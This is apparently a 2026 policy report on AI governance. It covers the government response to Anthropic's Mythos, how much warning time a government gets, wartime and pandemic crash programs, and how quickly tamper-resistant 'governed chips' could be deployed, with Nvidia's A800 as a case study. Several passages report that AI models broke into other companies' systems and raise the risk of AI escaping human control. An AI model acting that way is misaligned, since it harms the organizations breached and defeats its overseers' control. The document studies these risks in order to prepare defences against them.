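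On June 9, Anthropic released two successors, Mythos 5 and a version with stronger safeguards called Fable 5. The next day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of advanced models, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including those working for American companies. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that Anthropic had no easy way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it cut off everyone.

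The department could act this fast because it already had legal powers over exports. Mandatory testing would have needed new rules and people to carry them out. The order also shows that a narrow restriction can affect all of a company's users when the company cannot separate the restricted users from the rest.

The department lifted the restrictions on June 30. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticizes the reversals and adds that blocking a model just before release does not slow the development of the next one. At the end of June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request. That month, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called for stronger defenses. Uren (2026) infers in *Open-Weight Model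 Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep such abilities from attackers.

In July, American and British government testers jointly examined the Chinese model Kimi K3. NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, about a week before the model's weights were due to be released. Testers had therefore begun examining an open model while its release could still be called off, although they had no power to stop a Chinese company from releasing it.

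In August, the White House briefed several AI companies on its framework for reviewing new models but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fears that officials would quietly favor some companies. The framework was still unpublished on September 9, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it.

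On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The January deadline is almost ten months after the Mythos announcement.

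The table lists these steps alongside the year's events. A "binding duty" here means a new federal order or law that limits what a developer may do with a model.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Official act | Binding duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos | Finance officials warn bank chiefs | None |
| June 2 | – | Executive order asks for models 30 days before release | None |
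| June 9–12 | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Commerce Department restricts both | No access for foreign nationals, until June 30 |
| July 23 | Kimi K3 nears open release | US and UK publish a joint test | None |
| Early August | Meta discloses that its model breached another company's systems | White House reviews its framework privately with companies | None |
| September 29 | – | Companies sign the White House Accord | None; voluntary deadlines of December 31 and January 31, 2027 |
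| By December 4 | – | SAFE AI Act circulates as a draft | None yet; most measures would take 18 months to start |

The first binding duty came 66 days after the announcement and lasted 18 days. It applied to the successors of Mythos but not to Mythos itself, which had caused the alarm.

Congress has been slower. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, which are close to the kind that would need verification. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its measures would start in July 2028, more than two years after Mythos. If a mandate for governed chips had the same delay, it would add 18 months to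 the lead time unless engineers started work before it took effect.

### When a warning leads to restraint

Mythos alarmed officials without slowing AI development. Researchers have proposed conditions that a warning shot must meet to produce restraint. It has to happen while there is still time to act. People have to notice it, preferably all at once, and it must surprise them enough to change their minds. They must blame AI for it and conclude that development should slow down, not that they need more AI to protect themselves. Someone also needs to have a suitable policy ready.

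Even an enormous disaster can fail to meet these conditions. Covid-19 caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have since done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic, for example by stockpiling protective equipment or monitoring wastewater. If someone used AI to cause a pandemic, investigators might never prove it, since even the origin of Covid-19 is still disputed. Governments would also want AI to help develop vaccines, which would give them a reason to speed up AI development.

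Cyberattacks are easier to trace to AI, but people may not pay attention to them. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021, criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but not into the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, drivers lined up for gasoline, and the White House got involved. How much an attack disrupts daily life seems to matter more than how sophisticated it is.

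A warning can also speed up the technology. The Soviet Union's launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 was sudden, impossible to ignore and clearly the work of a rival. Americans concluded that they had to go faster. Congress passed a major education law within a year, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. If a Chinese model with the abilities of Mythos had been announced before any American one, it might have had a similar effect.

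Other warnings come to seem normal before anyone reacts. Drones have hunted soldiers in Ukraine since 2024, and in April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. Twenty years ago this would have seemed like science fiction, but each step was small enough that the press treated it as defense industry news. Reports of AI models breaking into other companies' systems could also come to seem normal. OpenAI's models did so in July, and by early August Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

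Mythos met some of the conditions. It was sudden, and nobody doubted that AI was responsible. But it had not visibly hurt anyone, and the skills that made it dangerous also made it useful for repairing software. Anthropic and its partners therefore used the model more. This was probably a sensible way to deal with software flaws, but it means that even a widely recognized warning created little demand for a limit.

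The evidence for these conditions is thin. It consists of a few well-known cases chosen because they illustrate the argument, and nobody seems to have counted how often comparable warnings led to restraint. The conditions are a useful checklist for an event that has just happened, but they are little help in predicting the next one.

### Why the next warning could be shorter or longer

The danger may begin before the public knows that a model exists. The OpenAI models that attacked outside organizations in July were unreleased, so testing at release would have come too late. For Mythos, the only sure notice of harm starting inside the company was the 24-hour check before staff began to use it. Capabilities can also jump without a new model. When AISI received a later version of Mythos, it completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before.

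The tests used to detect jumps in capability are also becoming too easy. AISI estimates the longest cyber task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. The longest task in its set takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, so the set cannot measure how much better the next model is. AISI has since built harder simulations, but OpenAI's newest models have already solved the hardest of them.

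Companies could also choose to give less notice. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) warns that improvised rules cover only the dangers officials happen to know about, and leave whatever developers conceal unregulated. If a developer finds that its next model can help design biological weapons, and no law requires a report, its executives may hesitate to tell the government. Improvising rules after one warning could therefore reduce the notice the government gets of later dangers.

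Automated research could shorten the intervals between jumps. The Institute for Progress notes that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted full automation of AI research by 2028. But the evidence that AI is already speeding up its own progress is mixed. Anthropic's tests suggest that Mythos began a new, steeper trend, while independent tests by Epoch AI had shown no recent acceleration in general capabilities as of August 2026. Shortages of data could keep automated research from moving much faster than research does today.

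The argument for longer notice is that Mythos followed years of smaller warnings. AISI has tracked the cyber abilities of AI since 2023. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, before staff at Anthropic had begun using Mythos widely, it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. A forecaster who extended the trend from early 2025 would still have expected a model like Mythos, but seven months later, around November 2026.

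By this reasoning, governments had well over a year to prepare. But a steady trend has no obvious point at which to begin, and governments can always wait for more data. The Institute for Progress suggests setting thresholds in advance, so that a particular level of automated research would trigger a shift of people and computing power toward safety or toward wider use of existing models. A threshold could also trigger the next stage of work on governed chips. A gradual trend would then give usable notice, provided that officials acted when a model crossed the threshold.

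How much notice a government needs also depends on the danger. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks may have been enough for defenders of important software, who could patch their own code. That seems optimistic for software as a whole. When Anthropic announced Mythos, software developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found, and Anthropic allows up to 135 days before it publishes the details of a flaw. For a flaw reported on April 7, that period would have ended on August 20, around the earliest date open models might have caught up. Vaccines, protective equipment and governed chips take far longer than patches.

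Recent forecasts suggest that little time remains. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), published on November 10, reports that all its forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that another group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. A simple model by the research organization METR, cited by the Institute for Progress, is less dramatic and projects that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

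By the estimates in the previous section, if engineers began an easy retrofit at the end of 2026, it would arrive in late 2028 at the earliest. That would be in time for the date METR forecasts but too late for the AI Futures Project's. Forecasts that move by a year or more in a single update may move again, so they are a better reason to start early than to give up on slower projects.

### How much warning time to plan for

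A reasonable estimate of the notice given by a capability jump is zero to nine months. There is no notice when the danger comes from a developer's own use of the model. The upper end applies to misuse by outsiders, if open models take up to seven months to catch up and the developer tells the government about six weeks before the public. Even nine months is less than the year that Scher and Thiergart allow for the fastest retrofit under very optimistic assumptions. But the estimate is based on one model and one kind of danger, and nobody knows whether abilities in biology would spread at the same speed.

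A warning shot might give six months to six years of notice. If the July break-ins were a warning about AI that escapes human control, and the greater danger arrives with fully automated research, the AI Futures Project's forecast implies about six to 17 months of notice, and METR's implies up to six years. A government would be wise to plan for about a year, because preparing too early usually does less harm than preparing too late. The evidence is weaker than it is for capability jumps, because the date of the greater danger comes entirely from forecasts.

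Political shocks could leave a few weeks to about two years to act, depending more on politics than on the technology. A threat of war like the one in Scher and Thiergart's scenario might allow only weeks. A scandal, such as the one involving the chipmaker Nvidia, may give legislators until the next congressional election, at most two years away. Support can disappear much sooner. In June 2026, the White House went from a voluntary order to a ban in ten days, then dropped the ban 18 days later. These estimates are mostly guesswork, because none of the year's events shows how long support for a lasting limit on AI would survive.

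## Crash programs in war and pandemic

Governments that begin work on governed chips only after a warning would have to hurry. Some governments have done so successfully with other technologies. In August 1940, American engineers began work on a radio small and tough enough to work inside an artillery shell. Less than 29 months later, sailors used it to shoot down a bomber. In 2020, regulators authorized two vaccines against a new coronavirus less than a year after its genetic sequence was published.

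*Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) compares the research efforts behind these successes and cites four years as the previous record for a vaccine. The Covid-19 vaccines were developed four times as fast, which is the speedup the government in the earlier invented example needed. But the comparison overstates how much faster the work went, because scientists had done much of it before the disease appeared.

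### A radio fired from a gun

Anti-aircraft crews in 1940 had to set a timer on each shell before firing it. If they were slightly wrong about when the shell would reach the aircraft, it burst harmlessly in front of the plane or behind it. Ships' crews made up for this by firing large numbers of shells, but this worked less and less well as aircraft got faster.

A proximity fuze makes the timer unnecessary. The American version transmits radio waves as the shell flies, and a nearby aircraft reflects some of them. The outgoing and returning waves combine into a ripple that grows stronger as the shell nears the aircraft. At about 70 feet, the ripple trips an electronic switch and the shell explodes, according to a history of the fuze by the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which Johns Hopkins University set up for the project.

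Before the proximity fuze program began, the US Navy had thought for a decade about a fuze that would react to the heat of an aircraft engine, but could not solve the engineering problems (Howeth 1963, *The Proximity Fuze*). British scientists had also tried to build a proximity fuze, and in September 1940 they gave the Americans a summary of their disappointing results.

The electronics were the hard part. Radios of that time used vacuum tubes, which are glass bulbs with fine wires inside. When fired from a naval gun, the tubes had to withstand 20,000 times the force of gravity and then keep working while the shell spun about 500 times a second. The whole fuze, including its battery and safety devices, had to fit into a space about the size of a pint milk bottle. Engineers could start from the miniature tubes already made for hearing aids, but those had never needed to withstand such forces.

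The physicist Merle Tuve led the project. Researchers worked simultaneously on fuzes that would respond to sound, heat, electric charge, magnetism or light. By early 1941 they had almost finished the light-sensitive one, but its photocells could not survive the spin, and it would have been useless at night. The Navy then told all its fuze contractors to concentrate on electronic fuzes.

Tuve also had five companies develop tubes. By his account, which APL quotes, all five designed tubes that survived firing. One company never got beyond laboratory production, despite spending two years and large sums on pilot lines. Another never made more than 4,000 tubes a day, and a third never more than 20,000. A fourth made two million tubes of such poor quality that the project set them aside. The fifth was making 260,000 a day by September 1944. All the prototypes worked, so if Tuve had relied on them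 to pick a single company, he could easily have picked the wrong one.

The first batteries often broke in the gun or went flat in storage aboard ship. Some engineers tried to improve them while others developed a battery that stays inactive until the gun fires. The shock of firing breaks a glass capsule of liquid, and the shell's spin then forces the liquid between the battery's plates. This version was ready for testing in February 1942.

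By then the Navy had decided to start production. On January 29, 1942, a gun crew had fired fuzes from a trial assembly line, and 52% of them worked at the end of a five-mile flight. The Navy told the Crosley Corporation to begin pilot production immediately, because a shell that worked half the time was far better than what ships had. A later test reached 70%. In August, the crew of the new cruiser USS Cleveland, on which Howeth was serving, destroyed all three radio-controlled target planes on the first day with four bursts.

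The Navy paid for mass production of the proximity fuze before it had been used in battle. Kolakowski's *Naval Proving Ground at Dahlgren and the Hidden History* credits Vice Admiral George Hussey with taking the risk of authorizing the first $85 million in contracts. Factories made about 500 fuzes a day in October 1942. By mid-November the Navy had 5,000 in California and rushed them to the Pacific, where gunners on the USS Helena first shot down a plane with them on January 5, 1943. By the end of 1944, factories were making more than 40,000 a day. They made 22 million in all, and the price fell from $732 each in 1942 to $18 in 1945.

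The project had begun almost 16 months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, so more than half of the time to first use had passed when the United States entered the war. The lead time extended beyond the first success because very few ships had the new shells. APL counts about 1.3 million fuzes by the end of 1943, some 40 months after the start, while Howeth gives almost two million.

The fuzes were useful long before every ship had enough of them. In 1943, crews fired about 9,100 five-inch shells with proximity fuzes and 27,200 with timers, and the Navy credited the proximity fuzes with 51% of the hits, or about three times as many hits per shell as the timers. Each shell helped regardless of what the others did. Governing a quarter of a country's AI chips would help much less, since a cheater could use the other three-quarters.

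### Vaccines for a virus nobody had seen

Coronaviruses enter human cells using a protein called the spike. A vaccine trains the immune system to recognize the spike. But the spike changes shape as the virus enters a cell, and the immune system responds best to the earlier shape. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* describes how, before the pandemic, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health found two small changes that hold the spikes of related viruses in that shape. They built on research into other respiratory viruses, including the one that causes MERS.

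When Chinese researchers posted the sequence of SARS-CoV-2 in January 2020, scientists already had a design for the vaccine's target. Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020) report in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* that manufacturing of Moderna's vaccine began immediately.

An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that the body's cells follow to make the spike protein. A company can target a new virus mainly by changing those instructions. Researchers had explored mRNA as a treatment since the 1990s, and Pfizer and BioNTech had worked together on influenza vaccines since 2018, according to *Breaking the mold with RNA*. But no mRNA vaccine had yet received a license.

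Okuyama's (2022) review, *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, compares BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that failed to develop an mRNA vaccine quickly. It attributes much of the difference to the years that BioNTech and Moderna had spent on research and on trials for other diseases. Those two companies also had more government help, so this comparison alone can't show how much the earlier work contributed.

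By March 2022, the US government had invested at least $31.9 billion in mRNA vaccines for Covid-19, of which only $337 million, or about 1%, came before the pandemic. Congress had also passed a law in 2006 that, according to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*, allowed the government to pay companies to develop several vaccines at once.

Companies normally test a vaccine in three phases, first on a few dozen people, then on up to several hundred, and finally on thousands. They usually wait for the results of one phase before paying for the next, partly because the last phase is so expensive. The table draws on *GAO's Operation Warp Speed (2021)*, the US Government Accountability Office's audit of the federal program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

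| Step | Usual practice | Covid-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Before human trials | At least half of the companies began human trials with some studies unfinished |
| First small human trial | Required | Kept, sometimes as part of phase 2 |
| Review before phase 3 | About six months at one company | Three weeks at the same company |
| Start of phase 3 | Usually after the earlier phases | Before the end of phase 1 |
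| Follow-up after the last dose | At least six months for a full license | A median of two months for emergency authorization |
| Large-scale manufacture | Mostly after approval | During the trials |

Most of these changes saved time by letting steps overlap, but the shorter follow-up meant that regulators accepted less evidence. They had some reason to do so, since most side effects appear within six weeks of vaccination and the trials continued after authorization.

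Parts of the vaccine trials could not be shortened. Volunteers received two doses three or four weeks apart, and researchers then watched them for about two months. With more money, researchers could recruit more volunteers, so that enough of them caught the virus to show whether the vaccine worked, but they could not speed up the immune response.

Haste also had less visible drawbacks. One company skipped finding the smallest effective dose and chose a dose it expected to be strong enough. It recognized that people might receive more vaccine than they needed, when vaccine was scarce.

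The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 and backed six vaccines of three types, in case some failed. Two received emergency authorization in December and a third by the following March. The vaccine from Sanofi and GSK had not started phase 3 trials by the end of January 2021.

According to *GAO's COVID-19 (2021)*, the US government's vaccine awards from March to June 2020 mostly paid for development, while those from July onward mostly paid for manufacturing or doses. So the government was buying vaccines about five months before it knew whether they worked. By mid-March 2021, it had committed at least $20 billion.

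Vaccine manufacturing was harder to speed up. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million they were due to deliver by the end of March. Too few plants could put vaccine into vials, and one manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction at vaccine plants, and diplomats sped up visas for technicians. The government also asked for 16 military staff to do quality control at two plants until the plants could hire their own. These efforts helped, and by March 27 the government had distributed about 180 million doses, but demand still exceeded supply.

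### Old and new ventilators

In March 2020, governments feared that hospitals would run out of ventilators. Britain wanted 30,000 available by the end of June and asked companies outside the medical industry to help.

Some manufacturers built ventilators based on existing designs. A consortium that included Airbus and Ford helped Smiths Medical make more of its portable ventilators and helped Penlon produce one adapted from its anesthesia equipment. Regulators approved Penlon's ventilator in mid-April, and by early July the consortium had built more than 13,000 ventilators of both types. Dyson, a maker of vacuum cleaners, designed a new ventilator and had a provisional order for 10,000, but in late April the government said it did not need them. Britain reached its target of 30,000 ventilators in early August, about a month late and well after the first wave of patients.

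In the United States, General Motors used its factory and suppliers to build a simplified version of a ventilator that a small company, Ventec, already sold. The government signed a $489 million contract for 30,000 of them in April, and the companies finished around the beginning of September. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory designed a new ventilator in 37 days and received emergency authorization on April 30. By then General Motors had been delivering ventilators for about two weeks, and NASA still had to find manufacturers. NASA's design seems to have been little used in American hospitals.

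A finished design had not been enough before the pandemic either, because the US government had no head start on production. In 2019, after years of development, it ordered 10,000 inexpensive ventilators from Philips, but none had arrived when the pandemic began. It then ordered 43,000 of a more expensive Philips model and canceled the rest of the order after 12,300. The cancellation was probably sensible, since hospitals needed far fewer machines than officials had feared in March.

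### What urgency can and cannot shorten

These programs used money to save time, mainly by running steps in parallel that would normally run in sequence. If an early step failed, the work on later steps would be wasted. Companies rarely take that risk on their own, but a government at war or in a pandemic may lose far more by waiting.

Crash programs also funded several designs at once as insurance. If each design independently has a 40% chance of being ready on time, a government that backs five has a 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%, chance of having at least one ready, even though no design progresses any faster. The American atomic bomb program did this with five methods of producing nuclear material. According to Gross and Sampat, its leaders planned pilot plants for all five in early 1942, and two of the methods had failed by early 1943.

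The calculation assumes that the designs fail for unrelated reasons. If all five depend on the same missing discovery, five are little better than one. Vannevar Bush, who led American wartime research, noted that most wartime technology relied on existing basic knowledge. The malaria program tested thousands of possible drugs, but its main success, chloroquine, came too late for the war. Another costly program failed to synthesize penicillin in time, though this hardly mattered because other researchers had learned to produce the natural drug in quantity.

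These failures are easy to forget, while the proximity fuze and the vaccines are famous because they succeeded, so their record is weak evidence of how often crash programs work. It is better evidence of which kinds of delay a program can remove once the basic science is in place.

Physical processes also limit how fast a crash program can go. An immune response takes weeks, and a silicon wafer takes months to go through a factory. A buyer can often get ahead of other customers, as the US government did by giving 18 vaccine supply contracts priority under the Defense Production Act. But once the buyer is first in line, paying more does not make the process itself much faster.

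Users also have to trust the product. The wartime researchers had one main customer, the military, which could order its forces to use what they made. Even so, APL sent staff to the Pacific to teach crews about the fuze and build their confidence in it. Vaccines needed the trust of millions of individuals, which was a good reason to keep the large final trials, although government funding for trials cannot guarantee that people will believe the results.

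### Whether chips could follow the same path

A government in a hurry could copy much of this for governed chips. It could fund rival designs and order chips in bulk before testing was finished. The ventilator programs suggest building on parts that companies already make, which favors retrofits based on network cards. Even so, these steps might save less time than hoped.

In the illustrative schedule for a new chip, the first chips are in use after 56 months. Starting the design while governments are still negotiating the standard would save 12 months. Shipping chips during security testing instead of afterward would save six more, and extra teams might cut the design stage from 18 months to 12. With all three changes, the first chips would be in use after 32 months, a little over half the original time.

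Old chips would still take another 32 to 47 months to become unimportant, for a total of 64 to 79 months, or between five and seven years. This is slightly longer than the five-year maximum in Scher and Thiergart's range for a crash program. The Navy did not have this problem, because the old timed shells did not make the new ones less useful. To save much more time, a government would have to buy back or retrofit the old chips.

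Security testing is the worst step to shorten. Half the early fuzes failed, but mostly independently of one another, so a crew could make up for duds by firing more shells. A governed chip, however, has to resist people who are trying to make it fail. If a state's engineers learn to open one enclosure without leaving a trace, they can probably open every enclosure of that type the same way.

Suppose a country secretly alters 5,000 chips, inspectors examine one chip in every 1,000, and they notice tampering in 70% of the altered chips they see. If each miss is a matter of chance, they will catch the country about 97% of the time, so a mediocre enclosure would be good enough. But if they miss the other 30% because one method of attack always works, the country will use it on all 5,000 chips and the inspectors will catch nothing.

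The attackers would also have plenty of chips to practice on. Allied commanders were so worried that Germany or Japan would copy the proximity fuze that until 1944 they banned its use wherever an enemy might recover an unexploded shell. Governed chips, however, would sit in data centers owned by the people the chips are meant to constrain. A state could take apart as many as it liked over several years and keep its findings secret.

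Vaccine trials offer little guidance for testing chip security. Researchers could count how many vaccinated volunteers fell ill, but a chip has to withstand attackers who study its defenses and look for ways around them. When security testers fail to break into a chip in six months, this shows only that those testers could not do it in that time. Hiring more testers helps, especially if they try different kinds of attack, but outsiders find some weaknesses only after years of work.

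Even the fuze program did not rush everything. A dud only wasted a shell, but a fuze that exploded as it left the gun could kill the crew. APL describes a safety standard of no more than one such explosion in a million rounds. Test firing could hardly have proved that the fuzes met this standard. Kolakowski puts the number of fuzes used for testing at 1.8 million, and if the true rate had been exactly one in a million, that many rounds would still have had about a one-in-six chance of producing no such explosion.

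The engineers therefore also checked the parts meant to prevent accidents. One was a switch that kept the fuze disarmed until the shell's spin had forced mercury through a porous wall. They redistilled the purest mercury on the market, spun samples of each day's switches to time them, and X-rayed the switches after rough handling. Tests continued throughout production. In late 1942, planes carried a tenth of each day's fuzes from California to Virginia for test firing. Governed chips would need similar care, as would any tamper sensor that could destroy accelerators by mistake.

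Frequent design changes are another problem. The Navy began mass production with what Howeth calls "fluid specifications," so that engineers could add improvements as they found them. This is a sensible way to build a weapon quickly. But if an American manufacturer changed a chip that China had spent months examining, Chinese experts would have to check the new version, including for any hidden weakness the change introduced. A program run this way could move quickly only if the other side trusted changes it had not examined.

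A verification agreement between rivals would fail if either side rejected the other's chips. Neither of the two successful programs had to satisfy a rival in this way. Britain gave the United States its military secrets in 1940 because both feared Germany. Gross and Sampat note that Operation Warp Speed did not work with the Chinese or Russian vaccine programs, and it still succeeded.

A crash program might work well for enforcing domestic rules or where inspectors visit often, but it is much less promising for chips that must resist attack by a state for years without inspection. An emergency program could produce such chips on schedule, but nobody would have good grounds for trusting them.

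Governments could do the slow part of this work before deciding whether to install anything. They could publish prototype enclosures, pay independent laboratories to attack them and invite experts from rival countries to attack them too. By Petrie and Aarne's estimate, the whole flexHEG effort would cost less than a third of what the US government spent on mRNA vaccines before the pandemic. If the prototypes survived several years of attacks, an emergency program could spend its money on manufacturing a design that people already had some reason to trust.

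## How fast an AI chip can be changed: Nvidia's A800

In the fall of 2022, Nvidia apparently took no more than nine weeks after learning of new US export limits to start producing a chip that met them. The new chip, the A800, was a version of the A100, a leading AI chip, with slower connections to other chips. Within a year, the US government decided that such chips were still too useful for training AI and restricted them too.

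Nvidia could make the A800 quickly because it only had to remove capability from an existing chip. A governed accelerator needs extra parts that can withstand attacks by the chip's owner, so its manufacturer could use only some of Nvidia's shortcuts.

### Slower links on the same chip

Data centers usually put A100s in servers of eight, where the chips exchange results over fast links that Nvidia calls NVLink. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an A100 has 12 of these links, each carrying 50 gigabytes per second, for a total of 600.

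On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of such chips to China. Its rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a license only if a chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips and also had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800.

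Nvidia learned roughly what the public rule would cover six weeks before it came out. Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* quotes a company filing about a government notice on August 26. The notice required licenses for the A100, the forthcoming H100 and any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both processing speed and chip-to-chip speed. Nvidia's engineers could therefore see that lowering either speed would be enough to avoid the requirement.

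Nvidia lowered the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second. *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022) reported that Nvidia confirmed on November 7, a month after the public rule, that it was offering the A800 in China. Nvidia said production had begun in its third quarter, which ended in October. The nine weeks are counted from the August notice to the end of that quarter, although Nvidia may have begun work before the notice. Lenovo Press, which publishes guides to Lenovo's servers, lists the link speed as the only difference between the two chips.

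Going by the numbers, Nvidia probably turned off four of the 12 links, though it could instead have slowed all of them. Chipmakers routinely disable parts of a chip. Large chips often have small manufacturing defects, so designers include more parts than they need and disable some at the end, typically by blowing tiny fuses on the chip. The original A100 had six stacks of memory, and Nvidia disabled one of them on every chip it sold, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces A100 80GB*. A manufacturer can therefore limit an existing design during final testing and packaging, without new circuits or masks, so even partly made chips can become the slower version.

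The limit also had to be permanent, because the rule covered any chip that was "programmable" to reach 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia said nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit.

### Why the slower chip was still good for training

An analyst Lee quoted called the slower links a clear downgrade for data centers that use thousands of chips together. But its size depends on how much time the chips spend waiting for the links. Moving the same data takes one and a half times as long at 400 gigabytes per second as at 600. A training run that spent 10% of its time waiting at the faster speed would therefore take 5% longer, and even one that spent 30% would take only 15% longer. A company can make up for that by buying more chips.

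The A800's links were still much faster than those between chips without NVLink, which communicate through the server's ordinary processor at 32 to 64 gigabytes per second.

*Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* (2023) tested A800s on a model with 7 billion parameters and found that training speed rose almost in proportion to the number of chips. The model was small, and the test did not include A100s for comparison, so it is weak evidence about the largest training runs. Chinese companies' orders are somewhat better evidence. In August 2023, Malay Mail (2023) relayed a Financial Times report that these companies had ordered $1 billion worth of A800s, about 100,000 chips, for delivery that year to build generative AI, and a further $4 billion worth of GPUs for 2024. The companies had few good alternatives, but they are unlikely to have spent so much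 on chips that were bad at training.

Nvidia used the same method for its next chip. The H800 was an H100 with chip-to-chip speed cut by about half, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent used it, according to Data Center Dynamics.

On October 17, 2023, the US government dropped the link-speed condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips outside the original rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability." From then on, any data center chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more needed a license, however slow its links. The A800 had kept the A100's processing power, so it now needed a license.

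The new rule also closed a loophole that Nvidia had not yet used, which was to split a powerful chip into smaller ones that each scored less than 4,800. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the government added a threshold for performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Data center chips that scored 1,600 or more needed a license if their density was at least 5.92. If an 800-square-millimeter data center chip scored 4,800 and a company split it in half, each half would score only 2,400 but would still have a density of 6, so it would need a license.

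The rule was due to take effect on November 17. Fortune (2023) cites a report that Nvidia was trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders to China before then. On October 24, Nvidia disclosed that the government had applied the rule to its chips immediately. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security rejected requests for longer notice, arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

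A mandate for governed chips would face the same problem on a larger scale. If a legislature gave manufacturers three years to comply, buyers who disliked the mandate could use that time to stock up on ordinary chips, which would then have to be replaced or retrofitted. A limit on purchases could prevent this, but it would need to start long before the new chips were ready.

By February 2024, about four months after the second rule, Nvidia was shipping other chips to China that did not need a license, according to Fortune (2024). So the company could respond quickly more than once. But China's share of its data center revenue had fallen from as much as a quarter to a mid-single-digit percentage, which suggests the second rule was harder to work around.

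A government could use Nvidia's method to impose a much harsher limit. If a manufacturer turned off every NVLink connection, splitting each layer of a model across eight chips would become 10 to 30 times slower, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. New chips with this limit could probably be ready within months. But companies also split large models across chips to answer users' questions, so the limit would slow permitted work too. Developers would look for ways to train with less communication between chips, and nobody could restore the links once the crisis was over.

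### What urgency could save on a new chip

The illustrative schedule for a governed chip allows 56 months from the decision to the first chips in use. A chip program could shorten this by overlapping steps, as earlier crash programs did, and by taking some shortcuts specific to chips.

Using security features that accelerators already have saves the most time. Some accelerators, for example, store a version number that prevents the owner from going back to older firmware. Petrie and Aarne also note that several companies make the parts of an accelerator, so some firmware changes may not need the main designer's help. Petrie estimates three to six months for licensing firmware, which is 12 to 15 months less than the schedule allows for designing new hardware. Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply that enough chips would have the mechanism about 1.7 to 3.9 years sooner with firmware or an easy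 retrofit than with an integrated design. These faster options are less secure, partly because outsiders cannot easily audit a proprietary chip. In a new chip, engineers could reuse proven blocks for storing keys and checking signatures, but they would still have to design the enclosure.

A manufacturer could also pay the factory to process its wafers first. These priority lots spend less time waiting between machines, but the bigger benefit may be avoiding the queue for a place in the factory. In a 2023 filing, Nvidia reported that it had at times waited more than 12 months for supplies and had paid premiums and deposits to secure future capacity. Fabrication and packaging take five months in the illustrative schedule, so a wait like that could add seven months or more. The schedule doesn't include a queue, so priority would mostly prevent this added delay rather than shorten the schedule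 itself.

Other customers' chips would have to wait instead. In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) noted that Nvidia had reportedly moved production capacity from its older H200 chips to its new Vera Rubin chips to meet American demand. The two compete for the same factories. A government that put governed chips first would therefore get fewer ordinary ones, which might suit it if it wanted to slow AI anyway.

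Security testing could start earlier, during the design stage, because testers don't need a working accelerator to attack an enclosure's walls and sensors. They could use mock-ups with a heater in place of the chip, while other teams attacked the guarantee processor in simulation. If several teams worked on different versions in parallel, a failure in one would not delay the others. The final devices would still need testing, because some weaknesses appear only once the real parts are assembled.

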